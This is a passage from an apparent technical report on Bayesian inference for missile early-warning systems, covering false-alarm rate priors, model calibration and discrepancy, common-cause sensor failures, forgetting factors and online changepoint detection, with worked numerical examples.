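If the prior over the false-alarm rate is Beta(a, b), where a and b work like counts of alarms and silences, then k false alarms in n quiet days turn it into Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with an average of (a + k) / (a + b + n). Starting from Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate as equally plausible, three false alarms in 300 quiet days give Beta(4, 298). The average rate is then 4/302, or 0.013, with a 95 percent probability that the true rate lies between 0.0036 and 0.029.

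For a single alarm, only the average matters. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.013, or about 72, and with the base rate of 0.001 the probability of attack is 0.067 instead of 0.087. The choice of prior still affects the result. If the engineers had started from Beta(1, 99), based on similar sensors, the average would be exactly 0.01 and the probability would be 0.087 again.

With two alarms, uncertainty about the false-alarm rate lowers the probability of attack. Suppose a second sensor of the same make, with the same unknown rate, also goes off. If there is no attack, the first alarm was a fourth false one, which suggests that this make of sensor is worse than its record showed. The chance of a false alarm from the second sensor is therefore 5/303, or 0.0165. The two alarms together give a 0.81 probability of attack, compared with 0.84 if the rate were known to be 0.013 and 0.90 if it were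 known to be 0.01.

A Beta prior also keeps the estimated false-alarm rate above zero. A sensor with no false alarms in 300 days has an observed rate of zero, and with that rate Bayes' rule gives a probability of 1 that the first alarm is an attack. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, the estimated rate is 1/302, and the probability of an attack after the first alarm is 0.22.

These counts assume that somebody knows the 300 days were quiet, which is easy to establish for missile launches and much harder for secret preparations. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) considers the case where nobody can check. Witnesses give n reports of the usual event and then one report of an unusual event, and the only evidence of their reliability is this same string of reports. As n grows, the probability that the unusual event happened tends to 0.5, because a long uniform record makes the event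 look rarer but also makes the witnesses look more reliable, and the two effects balance. A warning staff with historical evidence on how rare attacks are should not accept 0.5 after a first alarm. The result does show, however, that a long period without alarms cannot by itself establish whether attacks or false alarms are rarer.

Hit rates are usually estimated from far fewer trials. If a sensor detects 19 of 20 test launches, the same method gives an average hit rate of 0.91 and a 95 percent range from 0.76 to 0.99. This uncertainty hardly changes what an alarm means. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01, the probability of attack after one alarm is between 0.07 and 0.09. The uncertainty matters much more when there is no alarm, because a quiet day divides the odds of an attack by about 4 if the hit rate is 0.76, and by 99 if it is 0.99. A team that has tested its sensor on only 20 launches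 should therefore be wary of treating silence as strong evidence against an attack.

### Fitting a model of a missile launch

Counting works only for targets that the sensor has already met. To predict how it will respond to others, engineers need a model of the signal. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, set out the standard way to fit one:

observation = model(inputs, parameters) + discrepancy(inputs) + noise

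A model might predict how bright a missile's exhaust looks to an infrared satellite. Its inputs are quantities the engineers know for each test launch, such as the time since ignition and the viewing angle. Its parameters are quantities they don't know exactly, such as the exhaust temperature. Noise is the sensor's random error. The discrepancy is the difference between the true brightness and what the model predicts with its best parameters. It can arise, for example, because the model ignores exhaust gases that keep burning as they mix with air.

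Kennedy and O'Hagan wrote that modellers had typically adjusted the parameters ad hoc until the output matched the data, then predicted with those values. Their Bayesian method keeps the remaining uncertainty about the parameters and tries to correct the predictions for the discrepancy between the model's output and the data. One of their two examples was a real release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia.

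*Multi-Level Bayesian Calibration of a Multi-Component Dynamic System Model* (Kapusuzoglu, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes the fitting for gas turbine blades, and the procedure would be the same for a missile. The engineers first choose a prior distribution for each parameter, for the size of the noise and for the discrepancy. The discrepancy can be as simple as a constant bias. *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* (2026) prefers a Gaussian process because it does not fix the shape of the discrepancy curve in advance. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves in which nearby inputs get similar values.

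Next, a computer tries out candidate values. For each set of values it runs the model for every test launch, adds the discrepancy, and works out how probable the actual readings would be. Bayes' rule then gives

P(parameters, discrepancy, noise level | data) ∝ P(data | parameters, discrepancy, noise level) × P(parameters, discrepancy, noise level)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". There is rarely an exact formula for the result, so the computer draws samples from it, usually by Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method moves from one set of values to another and visits each region as often as its posterior probability warrants. It can take many thousands of model runs. If one run is slow, engineers replace the model with a surrogate, a fast approximation fitted to a limited number of runs.

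The computer then uses each sample to predict the brightness of a new launch, including discrepancy and noise. The share of predictions above the sensor's alarm threshold is the hit rate for that kind of launch.

### Why more launches may not help

The method's weak point is that the data show only the sum of the model and the discrepancy. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) points out that whatever values the parameters take, some discrepancy curve will make up the difference perfectly. Statisticians call such parameters unidentifiable.

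In an invented example, engineers expect an exhaust brightness of 8 units and a constant model bias of 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. They then observe so many launches that the noise averages out, leaving a mean reading of exactly 10. They now know that brightness plus bias is 10, but not how much each contributes. Because the two priors are equally wide, Bayes' rule splits the 2-unit difference equally, so the estimated brightness is 9, with a standard deviation of 0.7. More launches would not change this estimate, but a different prior would. If the engineers had allowed a standard deviation of 3 for the bias, the estimate would have been 8.2. This is an extreme case of what *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) describes, where the prior for the discrepancy can affect the parameter estimates however much data is collected.

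Leaving out the discrepancy is worse. O'Hagan gives the example of a machine that turns effort x into work. In the model, work equals βx, and the true β is 0.65. In reality the machine loses some output to friction and produces 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x). When O'Hagan fitted the model without a discrepancy term to 11 observations with x between 0.1 and 4, the estimate of β was 0.562, with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91 observations it was 0.571, with a standard deviation of 0.012. The extra data mostly reduced the uncertainty around a wrong estimate, and with unlimited data the estimate would settle on 0.565.

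Adding a Gaussian process for the discrepancy greatly widened the range of plausible values for β, but the range still excluded 0.65. Predictions at x = 1.5, inside the range of the data, became accurate and improved with more observations. More observations did not improve predictions at x = 6, outside the range of the data.

Knowledge from outside the data did help. O'Hagan required the discrepancy to be zero at zero effort and increasingly negative as effort increases, as friction would suggest. *Learning about Physical Parameters* (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, 2014) recovers the true parameter in the same example only with realistic priors of this kind.

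*Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) describes two other attempts to resolve the ambiguity. One defines the "true" parameters as those that bring the model closest to reality on average, and the other prevents the discrepancy from having the same effect as a small change in the parameters. Both give a definite answer, but for O'Hagan's machine it would again be 0.565, which is the best value for the wrong model and not the machine's real efficiency. A third approach, in *Shrinkage-Constrained Functional Calibration for Complex Computer Models* (2026), keeps each parameter near a best estimate unless the data support a different value. This makes the fit more stable but depends on the estimate being good.

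*Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) advises measuring several outputs, or the same output under several conditions, which is a more promising approach for missiles. Physics predicts how a hotter exhaust changes the brightness in two infrared bands, and an error in the model will probably not follow the same pattern.

### From test launches to a foreign missile

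Engineers who have fitted the model to their own country's missiles can use it with some confidence for the same missiles at viewing angles between those they tested. Applying it to a foreign missile with a different engine and propellant is extrapolation, like predicting at O'Hagan's x = 6, and the discrepancy learned from domestic launches may not apply at all.

Suppose the model predicts that the foreign missile will have a brightness of 100 units, with a standard deviation of 10, and the sensor alarms above 83.5 (these numbers are again invented). The predicted hit rate is then 0.95. If the missile is really 10 percent dimmer than predicted, the hit rate is only 0.74. An alarm is still nearly as strong evidence of a launch, but silence is much weaker evidence against one. The system divides the odds of a launch by about 20 each time the sensor stays silent, when it should divide them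 by about 4.

The analysis should include a discrepancy term for the unfamiliar engine. If the term has a standard deviation of 15 units, the predicted hit rate falls to 0.82. Data from domestic launches alone can't determine that standard deviation, so someone has to choose it. Engineers could get some idea of a reasonable value by fitting the model to all but one type of missile and measuring the prediction error on the type they left out.

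Agahi suggests using AI to compare suspected launches with known infrared signatures, but this has the same limitation. A poor match could mean that there was no missile or that the missile was new. Agahi also notes that even a correctly identified launch need not be a threat, because whether it is one depends on the political and military context.

### Fitting while the system runs

Engineers have mostly used Kennedy and O'Hagan's method offline, on data already collected, according to *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026). Repeating the whole calculation for every new reading takes too much computing. Telling parameters from discrepancy is also even harder online, because an unexpected reading could justify changing either one, or a machine-learning component if the system has one.

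Much of the recent work on this concerns digital twins, which are virtual copies of physical systems, updated with data from the real ones. *Sequential Bayesian parameter-state estimation in dynamical systems with noisy and incomplete observations* (2025) applies recursive updating to a twin's parameters as well as its current state. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues update parameters with a particle filter, which keeps a large set of candidate parameter values and reweights them whenever a measurement arrives.

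Manikkan, Rhee and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian thermal digital twin for a space habitat subjected to an impact*, built a digital twin for a problem that resembles warning. The twin has to use temperature readings to detect meteorite damage to a lunar habitat's protective layer and estimate how long the crew has before a wall gets too cold. The habitat is a laboratory test rig at Purdue University. Its protective layer is simulated by software that controls the cooling of real wall panels.

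The researchers first fitted 98 unknown quantities offline, using a test in which they varied the panel temperature between −55°C and 40°C. They fitted the model to the first 60 percent of the data, and its predictions matched the rest very well. They then fixed the physical parameters at their median values. During operation, the twin estimated only the layer's thickness at each panel, the loss of thickness and the time of impact.

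They kept this list short because of the problem O'Hagan describes. When they let three more constants vary, one of them dominated the results, and its effect was hard to distinguish from that of the damage. So they fixed all three at values found by trial and error, and they say their results depend on this choice. The twin has no separate discrepancy term, so any error in the fixed values can end up in the damage estimate.

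In the main experiment, software removed 87.5 percent of the layer at panels 7, 8 and 9. The twin correctly reported damage at panels 7 and 9 but missed panel 8, which had no temperature sensor on the inside. Each update took between two and seven minutes on a laptop. The first estimate of the time left was too low, and its 95 percent range missed the true value, but the next two ranges contained it.

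This is one experiment on one rig, and the engineers knew what kind of damage to look for. The same approach could still suit a warning system. Developers would fit most of the sensor model offline, where there is plenty of test data, and let live data change only the few quantities that an attack would affect. This requires the offline values to stay accurate, which they won't if the sensor ages or the environment changes.

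### When every sensor has the same fault

Each sensor's error rates, however well estimated, don't determine how often all the sensors will be wrong together. A common-cause failure is one fault or deception that makes several supposedly independent sensors err at the same time. Agahi mentions that technical faults have already caused several nuclear false alarms.

Such a fault puts a limit on what agreement can prove. Let c be the probability that, on a quiet day, a single fault triggers every sensor. The probability that all of them alarm on a quiet day is then at least c, however many there are. The probability that they all alarm during a real attack is at most 1. So

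likelihood ratio of unanimous alarms ≤ 1 / c

If c is 0.001, the ratio can't exceed 1,000. With a base rate of 0.001, the posterior odds can't exceed 1,000 to 999, so the probability of attack never gets above about one half. The table uses the sensors from the running example, each with a hit rate of 0.95 and a total false-alarm rate of 0.01, and assumes that they detect or miss real attacks independently.

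| Sensors, all alarming | Probability of attack if errors are independent | Probability if one fault can trigger all, c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.46 |
| 5 | above 0.9999 | 0.44 |
| 10 | above 0.9999 | 0.37 |
| 20 | above 0.9999 | 0.26 |

From three sensors on, the probability in the last column falls as more sensors agree. Each sensor has a one in twenty chance of missing a real attack, so an attack would set off all 20 only 36 percent of the time, while the fault sets off all of them every time. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police line-ups. They took the witnesses' error rates from staged crimes, assumed even odds that the suspect was guilty, and supposed that one line-up in a hundred was biased so that 90 percent of witnesses would pick the suspect, guilty or not.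 Under these assumptions, no number of unanimous witnesses could make guilt 95 percent certain. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 was biased, ten unanimous witnesses were weaker evidence than three.

The decline depends on sensors missing real attacks independently of one another. If an attack is so obvious that every working sensor will detect it, unanimity is no longer suspicious and the probability stays near one half. The upper limit holds in either case.

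Adding a different kind of sensor works much better than adding more of the same. Two alarms from sensors with a shared fault give a posterior probability of 0.46. One more alarm, from a sensor with the same error rates that the fault cannot affect, raises this to 0.99. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats components as likely to fail together if they are similar in, for example, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Software can also link components, and *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) studies such common-cause failures in digital control systems. An AI-based warning system that runs one model on every sensor's data has this kind of link even if the sensors come from different makers.

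The size of c is hard to determine. Nuclear plants have some of the best records, and *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often their redundant parts fail together. For motor-driven pumps, about one failure in 93 (0.0107) involves two pumps at once. If false alarms behaved like pump failures, c would be about 0.0001 in the running example, and the limit on the probability of attack would rise to 0.90. There is no particular reason to expect false alarms to behave this way, and the pump figure itself varies with the cause, up to 0.035 for environmental causes.

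Plants are also recording fewer complete common-cause failures, which makes the rate harder to estimate. Ma and colleagues count 25 in the five years from 1997 to 2001, but only 2 in the four years from 2017 to 2020. A warning system has even less data. If it runs for three years without a joint false alarm, the Beta method starting from Beta(1, 1) estimates c at 1/1,097, barely below the 0.001 in the table. Reaching one in a million from the record alone would take more than 2,700 years without a joint false alarm. Any claim of such a low figure therefore relies on an argument about the design, and that argument has to cover an adversary who deceives several sensors at once.

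### Simulating attacks that have never happened

Many of the events that matter most have no real examples to fit a model to, but simulation can supply as many as needed. Kennedy and O'Hagan's second example was a simulated nuclear accident exercise.

The case for simulation is strongest where physics governs the signal. Exhaust gases obey known physical laws, so a missile's signal can be simulated even if the missile has never been fired, and in weather and at viewing angles that test ranges can't provide. Simulation can also reveal design faults before a system is in use. When Manikkan and colleagues removed all the wall sensors from their simulated habitat and left only the air temperature sensor, the digital twin still reported no damage after the impact.

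But simulated data reflect only what people put into the simulator. If engineers simulate 10,000 launches of the foreign missile and the sensor detects 9,500, the hit rate appears to be 0.95, give or take 0.004. If the real missile is 10 percent dimmer than the model assumes, however, the true hit rate is 0.74. The twin's simulated tests overstated its accuracy in the same way, because Manikkan and colleagues generated the data with the twin's own model, while the forecast that missed came from the real rig.

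Engineers can make simulated tests harder by building in error. *Bayesian Data Integration and Model Updating in Probabilistic Digital Twins* (2026) does this for a simulated beam that bends under a load. The measurement errors are 1 percent of the displacement, but the digital twin models them with a constant standard deviation of 2 centimeters. For the missile, engineers could draw a new discrepancy for every simulated launch, which would lower the hit rate to a more realistic 0.82.

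A machine learning classifier trained on real quiet days and simulated attacks may learn to recognize the simulator instead of the attack, since simulated data often lack the small flaws of real sensor data. A simple check is to run it on simulated quiet days. If it raises many more alarms on those than on real quiet days, it is probably reacting to the simulation.

The case for simulation is weakest in strategic warning, because no equations describe how a government decides to go to war. Analysts or a language model could produce the tens of thousands of cases that Balakrishnan and colleagues' interviewees wanted by writing imaginary crises. But these cases would contain only their writers' assumptions about how crises develop, so a system trained on them would learn nothing beyond those assumptions.

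Those beliefs may still be useful as a prior over the parameters, provided the system doesn't count each simulated crisis as if it were a real one. Suppose a system detects 95 percent of simulated attacks and then only three of the first five real ones. If the simulations count as 20 cases, the estimated hit rate falls to 0.88. If they count as 10,000, the estimate stays at 0.95, and correcting it would take thousands of real attacks.

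## Adapting when the environment changes

A sensor's fitted error rates are correct only as long as the sensor and its surroundings stay the same. Lenses get dirty, engineers install new software, and an adversary starts holding exercises in months that used to be quiet. A change in the process that generates the data is called a distribution shift. A warning system has to detect the shift and discard outdated estimates while keeping the little information it has about attacks, which methods that adapt quickly tend to discard as well.

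### What can change

In a label shift, only the base rate changes. For example, a border dispute might make an attack ten times as likely without changing how often the radar alarms on days with an attack or on days without one. In the running example, a base rate ten times higher raises the probability of attack after one alarm from 0.087 to 0.49. The sensor model can stay the same, and only the base rate has to be updated. Statisticians can sometimes estimate the new rate from unlabelled data.

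In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but any given input means the same as before. An agency might start buying images from a satellite that mostly passes over northern bases in winter. A row of fuelled bombers is just as worrying in snow, but a classifier trained on few images of snowy airfields will make more mistakes there. Engineers can collect more of these images, mostly on quiet days.

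In concept drift, the meaning of an indicator changes. The National Indications Center's list of indicators included bombers moving to forward bases. Suppose the chance of seeing this on a given day is 0.5 if an attack is coming and 0.005 if not. The likelihood ratio is then 100, and with a base rate of 0.001 the sighting raises the probability of attack to 0.091. If the adversary starts practising the move about every ten days, the chance of seeing it on a quiet day rises to 0.1. The likelihood ratio falls to 5 and the same sighting gives a probability of 0.005, but a system that keeps the old ratio will still calculate 0.091 and raise the alarm at every exercise.

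All of these shifts can make alarms more frequent, but they need different corrections, and the staff can't tell from a count of alarms which correction is right. The staff should raise the base rate after the border dispute, retrain the classifier after the satellite purchase, and lower the likelihood ratio after the exercises.

### Forgetting factors

The simplest way to adapt is to discount old data a little at every step. With a forgetting factor λ, a number below one, the daily update of the Beta counts for a sensor's false-alarm rate becomes

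new a = λ × old a + (1 if the sensor alarmed, otherwise 0)

new b = λ × old b + (1 if it stayed silent, otherwise 0)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and setting it to 0 keeps only the latest reading. A reading from k days ago has a weight of λ^k, and over a long history the weights add up to 1 + λ + λ² + … = 1 / (1 − λ). *Dynamic trees for streaming and massive data contexts* (2012) points out that the effective amount of data can never exceed this limit. With λ = 0.98, the limit is equivalent to 50 daily readings at full weight. A reading from 50 days ago has 0.36 times the weight of a new one, and a reading from 100 days ago has 0.13 times the weight.

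The Kalman filter can also discount older data, using a forgetting factor, λ. *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes*, a review of medical prediction models, describes dividing the variance of the estimate by λ at each step, so a factor of 0.98 raises the variance by about 2 percent before each new reading. This keeps the variance from becoming so small that new readings barely change the estimate.

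*Distribution-Free One-Pass Learning* (2017) describes the choice of forgetting factor as a trade-off between stability and sensitivity, and compares exponential forgetting to a sliding window like the one Schweitzer's office used. *CRPS Learning* (2021), a paper on combining several experts' forecasts, finds that little or no forgetting usually works best, though forgetting makes sense when forecasters expect sudden breaks.

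Some systems also forget even when no one has set a forgetting factor. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, exact Bayesian updating does not forget, but approximate updating has no such guarantee. Large models generally need approximations, so their developers should test whether the models retain old knowledge after updates.

### What a short memory does to a rare event

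If attacks occur on one day in 1,000, a memory of 50 days contains 0.05 attacks on average. The table shows how much longer the memory must be to contain a useful number of attacks.

| Forgetting factor | Effective memory in days | False alarms in memory, at 0.01 a day | Attacks in memory, at 0.001 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
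| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |

A memory of 10,000 days is 27 years, during which the adversary may have changed its government, its weapons and its plans.

A forgetting factor can make a warning system underestimate the risk before an attack and overestimate it afterward. A historical record of 10 attacks in 10,000 days gives a base rate of 0.001. With a forgetting factor of 0.98, a year without an attack lowers the estimate to about 0.00011. A quiet year should hardly have changed it, since 69 percent of years are quiet when the base rate really is 0.001. Because the estimate is now nine times too low, alarms from two independent sensors would give a probability of attack of 0.50 instead of 0.90. If an attack does come, the estimate jumps to 0.018, which is 18 times too high, and the next single alarm gives a probability of 0.63.

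The obvious precaution is to use a different forgetting factor for each quantity. A sensor that reports its background noise every minute collects 1,000 readings in under 17 hours, so the estimate of its noise level can discount old data quickly, while the estimate of the base rate discounts old data very slowly.

Another option is to forget towards a fixed prior instead of towards nothing. *Bayesian deterministic decision making*, a study of how humans and animals choose between uncertain rewards, uses the formula

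distribution for the next step = α × current posterior + (1 − α) × fixed Beta prior

where α is the probability that the reward rate has stayed the same. A simpler version for a warning system pulls the Beta counts back towards their starting values each day. If the fixed prior over the base rate is Beta(1, 999) and the forgetting factor is again 0.98, the estimate settles at 0.00095 during a long quiet spell and rises to 0.0019 after an attack, which is much more sensible. But the prior now does nearly all the work. If attacks really came once every 100 days, the estimate would average only about 0.0014.

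Combining several forgetting rates doesn't remove the conflict either. *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time* (2026) shows that a suitable mixture of rates produces a memory with both fast and slow decay. Giving equal weight to factors of 0.98 and 0.9999, for instance, would leave an attack from 1,000 days ago with a weight of 0.45, compared with about two billionths under 0.98 alone. But if the system estimates the base rate from these weighted counts, the last 50 days supply less than 1 percent of the total weight, so the estimate still adapts slowly.

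A system could also choose its memory length by comparing how well different lengths have predicted recent data. *Adaptive estimation of the Gutenberg–Richter b value using a state space model*, a study of earthquake statistics, averages 21 estimates made with different methods and window lengths, giving more weight to those that fitted recent events best. *Bayesian Models of Data Streams with Hierarchical Power Priors* (2017) puts a prior on the forgetting factor and updates it as data arrive. Almost all of a warning system's data would come from quiet days, so these methods would mainly select the memory length that best predicts quiet days.

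### Changepoint detection step by step

Forgetting factors discount old data at the same rate whether or not anything has changed. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, instead estimate when the last changepoint, an abrupt change in the data-generating process, occurred. Their method keeps a probability for every possible run length, which is the number of readings since the last changepoint. The hazard rate, H, is the probability that the current run ends at any given step. With daily readings and a change every 100 days on average, H is 0.01.

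When a new reading arrives, the method first works out how probable that reading was under each run length, using only the data from that run. It then computes two kinds of weight. The growth weight is for the case where the run continues:

weight of run length r + 1 = P(run length r) × P(reading | data in that run) × (1 − H)

The reset weight is for the case where the run ends after this reading:

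weight of run length 0 = sum over all r of P(run length r) × P(reading | data in that run) × H

The method divides each weight by the total to get a probability for each run length. It then adds the reading to the data of every run that continued, while a run of length zero starts again from the prior over the parameters. To forecast the next reading, it makes one forecast per run length and averages them, weighted by the probabilities.

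For example, suppose a sensor has been silent for 98 days. Each run starts from a Beta(1, 1) prior over the alarm rate, which has a mean of 0.5, so after 98 silent days the mean for this run is 0.01. Assume a 0.99 probability that the 98-day run is still going and a 0.01 probability that a new one has just begun. (A full calculation would also give some weight to the run lengths in between.) The sensor then alarms on three days in a row. Engineers investigate each alarm and find no threat, so all three are false.

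The first alarm has a probability of 0.01 under the long run and 0.5 under the new one. With H = 0.01, the growth weights are 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0098 for the long run and 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.00495 for the new run. The reset weight is (0.0099 + 0.005) × 0.01 = 0.00015. The total is 0.0149, so the probability that the long run has continued falls to 0.66.

| Day | Reading | Probability that the long run continues | Probability that a newer run has begun | Forecast probability of an alarm the next day |
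|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | silent | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| 99 | alarm | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 100 | alarm | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 101 | alarm | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.79 |

After two alarms the forecast is 0.71, whereas a system with a forgetting factor of 0.98 and a long history of silences would forecast only 0.04, because it discounts old silences gradually. The method also recovers from a single false alarm. If the sensor had been silent on day 100, the probability of the long run would have returned to 0.84.

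The result depends on the hazard rate, which somebody has to choose. A higher hazard rate makes the method more sensitive, as *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) notes. If H were 0.001 instead of 0.01, and the new run's starting weight were lowered to match, the long run would still have a probability of 0.37 after two alarms.

Adams and MacKay tested the method on measurements from a drilled well, on stock returns from 1972 to 1975, and on the dates of coal mine explosions that killed at least ten men between 1851 and 1962. The coal mine test is the most similar to a warning problem because the unknown parameter is the rate of disasters. They assumed that this rate changed every 1,000 weeks on average.

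The same approach would struggle with surprise attacks. If the true base rate dropped from 0.001 to 0.0001 a day, each quiet day would favor the lower rate by a factor of only 1.0009. The evidence would take about nine years without an attack to reach 20 to 1. The system could detect a rise in the base rate sooner, but only from the attacks it was supposed to warn of.

### How the methods fit together

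Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2024), in *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments*, show that many adaptive methods differ in only five choices. Three concern the model: how parameters predict readings, which auxiliary variable describes the change (such as the run length), and which prior over the parameters follows from each value of that variable. The other two concern computation: how to calculate the posterior over the parameters, and how to weight the possible values of the auxiliary variable. The forecast is a weighted average over those values, as in Adams and MacKay's method.

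The framework is "generalised" because it allows other measures of fit in place of the likelihood, including some that limit the effect of outliers. The choice of prior does most to determine how a method forgets:

| Method | What it tracks about change | Prior over the parameters for the next reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayesian updating | Nothing | The last posterior |
| Added noise, as in many Kalman filters | Nothing | The last posterior with a larger variance |
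| Gradual return to the prior | An estimated degree of change | A mixture of the last posterior and the original prior |
| Adams and MacKay | Run length | The posterior from the current run, or the original prior after a change |
| The framework's new hybrid | A single run length | A mixture as above, or the original prior if a change is probable enough |

The last row is a hybrid method that Duran-Martin and colleagues built from existing parts to handle both gradual and abrupt change. They tested it in a simulation where a classifier tracked two parameters. At each step there was a 1 percent chance that both parameters would jump to random values between −2 and 2. Otherwise they drifted by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01. A version of Adams and MacKay's method that kept only one run length made the most errors, while the hybrid, the added-noise method and the gradual return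 to the prior did about equally well. The restriction to one run length largely explains that poor result, because when Adams and MacKay's method could keep more than three, its best version did better than the hybrid, though it used more memory.

In a second simulation, the parameters moved smoothly in a circle, by 5 degrees per step for 720 steps. More run lengths helped there too, but Adams and MacKay's method always performed worse than the hybrid because it assumes that the parameters stay constant between changepoints, and here they changed at every step.

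The researchers tested the framework on real data by forecasting electricity demand one hour ahead from the weather with a small neural network. The data were 31,912 hourly readings from March 2017 to November 2020. They tuned each method on the first 300 readings, about 13 days, and then let it run. Around March 7, 2020, the daily cycle of demand largely disappeared, probably because of Covid lockdown rules. The hybrid and the added-noise method adapted fastest, and the hybrid had the lowest error over the whole period. The one-run-length version of Adams and MacKay's method had reset about twice a day before the lockdown, apparently in response to the ordinary daily cycle, but stopped resetting after the change.

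However, a method can forecast well and still miss changes. In 100 simulated series, the hybrid method forecast most accurately but detected far fewer changepoints than there were. Another method detected about the right number but forecast less accurately. Warning staff may care more about detecting a change in an adversary's behavior than about predicting tomorrow's reading.

### Partial resets and separate memories

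A full reset after every changepoint is often wasteful. Doctors face the same problem when they refit a prediction model using only recent patients. According to *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, the refitted model reflects the new conditions sooner, but it is based on fewer cases and may perform poorly if the change was temporary. *ARCADE* (2025), a method for controlling robots, therefore discounts old knowledge after a changepoint by an adjustable amount, from keeping all of it to dropping all of it.

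*Online Change-Point Detection in Linear Regression with Autoregressive Errors* (2026) describes a method that can reset one part of a model while keeping another. At each step it considers resetting the regression coefficients, the noise level, both, or neither. A warning system could similarly reset its estimate of a sensor's false-alarm rate after a software update while keeping its estimate of the base rate of attacks. The method never resets a third group of parameters, because letting more parts change makes it harder to tell which of them did.

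For rare events, *A Predictive View on Streaming Hidden Markov Models* (Duran-Martin, 2026) is the most promising successor to the framework. Its hidden states are regimes, each with its own parameters. For a warning system, these could be peace, tension and preparation for war. Under each possible sequence of regimes, a new reading changes only the parameters of the regime active at the time. Ten years of peace would therefore leave intact what the system had learned about war preparations, whereas a forgetting factor would have erased it.

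The number of possible histories grows exponentially, so the method keeps only the most probable ones and gives the rest zero weight. On quiet days, it would usually drop the histories in which preparations have begun first. These zeros are less permanent than the ones that troubled Schweitzer's office, because every remaining history can switch to any regime at the next step. Still, evidence from before the switch is lost, and that could include a slow build-up of weak signs. In a simulated test with three regimes and only two histories kept, the method had an average error of 0.8, against 0.9 and 1.0 for two older methods. The regimes in that test recurred, whereas a warning system may need to recognise one it has never seen.

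Another successor, *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking* (Gerson, Routtenberg and colleagues, 2026), makes fast adaptation practical for neural networks. The method uses past examples of changing conditions to learn a small set of numbers that control a whole network, then tracks those numbers with a Kalman filter. In a test on a stream of photographs with gradually changing distortions, the network misclassified 41.8 percent of the images without adaptation. With five correctly labelled images at each step, the error fell to 16.1 percent, compared with 29.5 percent for standard gradient descent with the same labels.

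Warning systems rarely get such labels. Engineers could feed known test signals into a sensor several times a day, as the radio receivers in the same study adapt using known pilot signals. But there is no equivalent test signal for an adversary's intentions.

Large pretrained models may be able to do some of this without an explicit changepoint method. In *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sequences of 30 examples in which the underlying rule changed once. The transformers came close to the optimal Bayesian forecast, which averages over every possible position of the change. Before the change, models that weren't given its exact date made larger errors than a model that was, because they had to allow for the possibility that the rule had already changed. Supplying known dates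 also improved a pretrained model's forecasts of infectious diseases and of market volatility around US central bank announcements, without retraining. Warning staff should likewise enter the changes they know about, such as a sensor's software update or an announced exercise, so that the system doesn't have to infer them.

### Noise, a new normal, or the threat

In the changepoint example, engineers investigated every alarm and found nothing. In a real crisis, they may not know for weeks whether an alarm was false. If the detector runs on raw alarms, it will treat the first days of an attack as the start of a new run. After three alarms, it forecasts another with a probability of 0.79. If the system uses that figure as the new false-alarm rate, it stops warning of the attack, because the next alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.79, or about 1.2, instead of 95.

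*Learning and forgetting using reinforced Bayesian change detection* describes how researchers throughout science face a similar problem when they have to decide whether a surprising reading is an outlier or a sign that the environment has changed, and how they usually decide by making arbitrary assumptions about the environment's stability. Warning staff also have to consider that the reading may be a sign of the threat itself.

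The table compares these explanations for an unbroken series of alarms, using invented probabilities. Just before the first alarm, there is a 0.01 chance that the sensor's behavior has changed and a 0.001 chance that preparations for an attack have begun. If the sensor's behavior has changed, every alarm rate is equally plausible. If preparations have begun, the sensor alarms with a probability of 0.95 each day. Otherwise, the alarms are noise, with a probability of 0.01 each day. For simplicity, neither change reverses.

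| Alarms in a row | Noise | New normal | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| 3 | below 0.001 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 10 | below 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Three alarms are enough to rule out noise, but even ten don't show whether the sensor has changed or an attack is coming, since both would produce an alarm nearly every day. Which is more likely depends mostly on the assumed chances of each. If the assumed chance of a sensor change were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the probability of a threat after three alarms would be 0.77 instead of 0.26. Maintenance records may help engineers choose between 0.001 and 0.01, but the staff has no comparable record of how often preparations for an attack begin.

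An outlier-robust update wouldn't resolve this, because it mainly protects against isolated strange readings. As with common-cause failures, a different kind of evidence, such as a technician's inspection, would help more.

Developers can also stop the system from adapting to an attack by updating the false-alarm rate only with days that someone has later confirmed were quiet. Confirming that there were no secret preparations can take months, and in the meantime the system keeps giving full weight to alarms from a faulty sensor. Confirmation is also less reliable against an adversary that changes its behavior so gradually that each day looks quiet.

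## Re-estimating the base rate from unlabelled data

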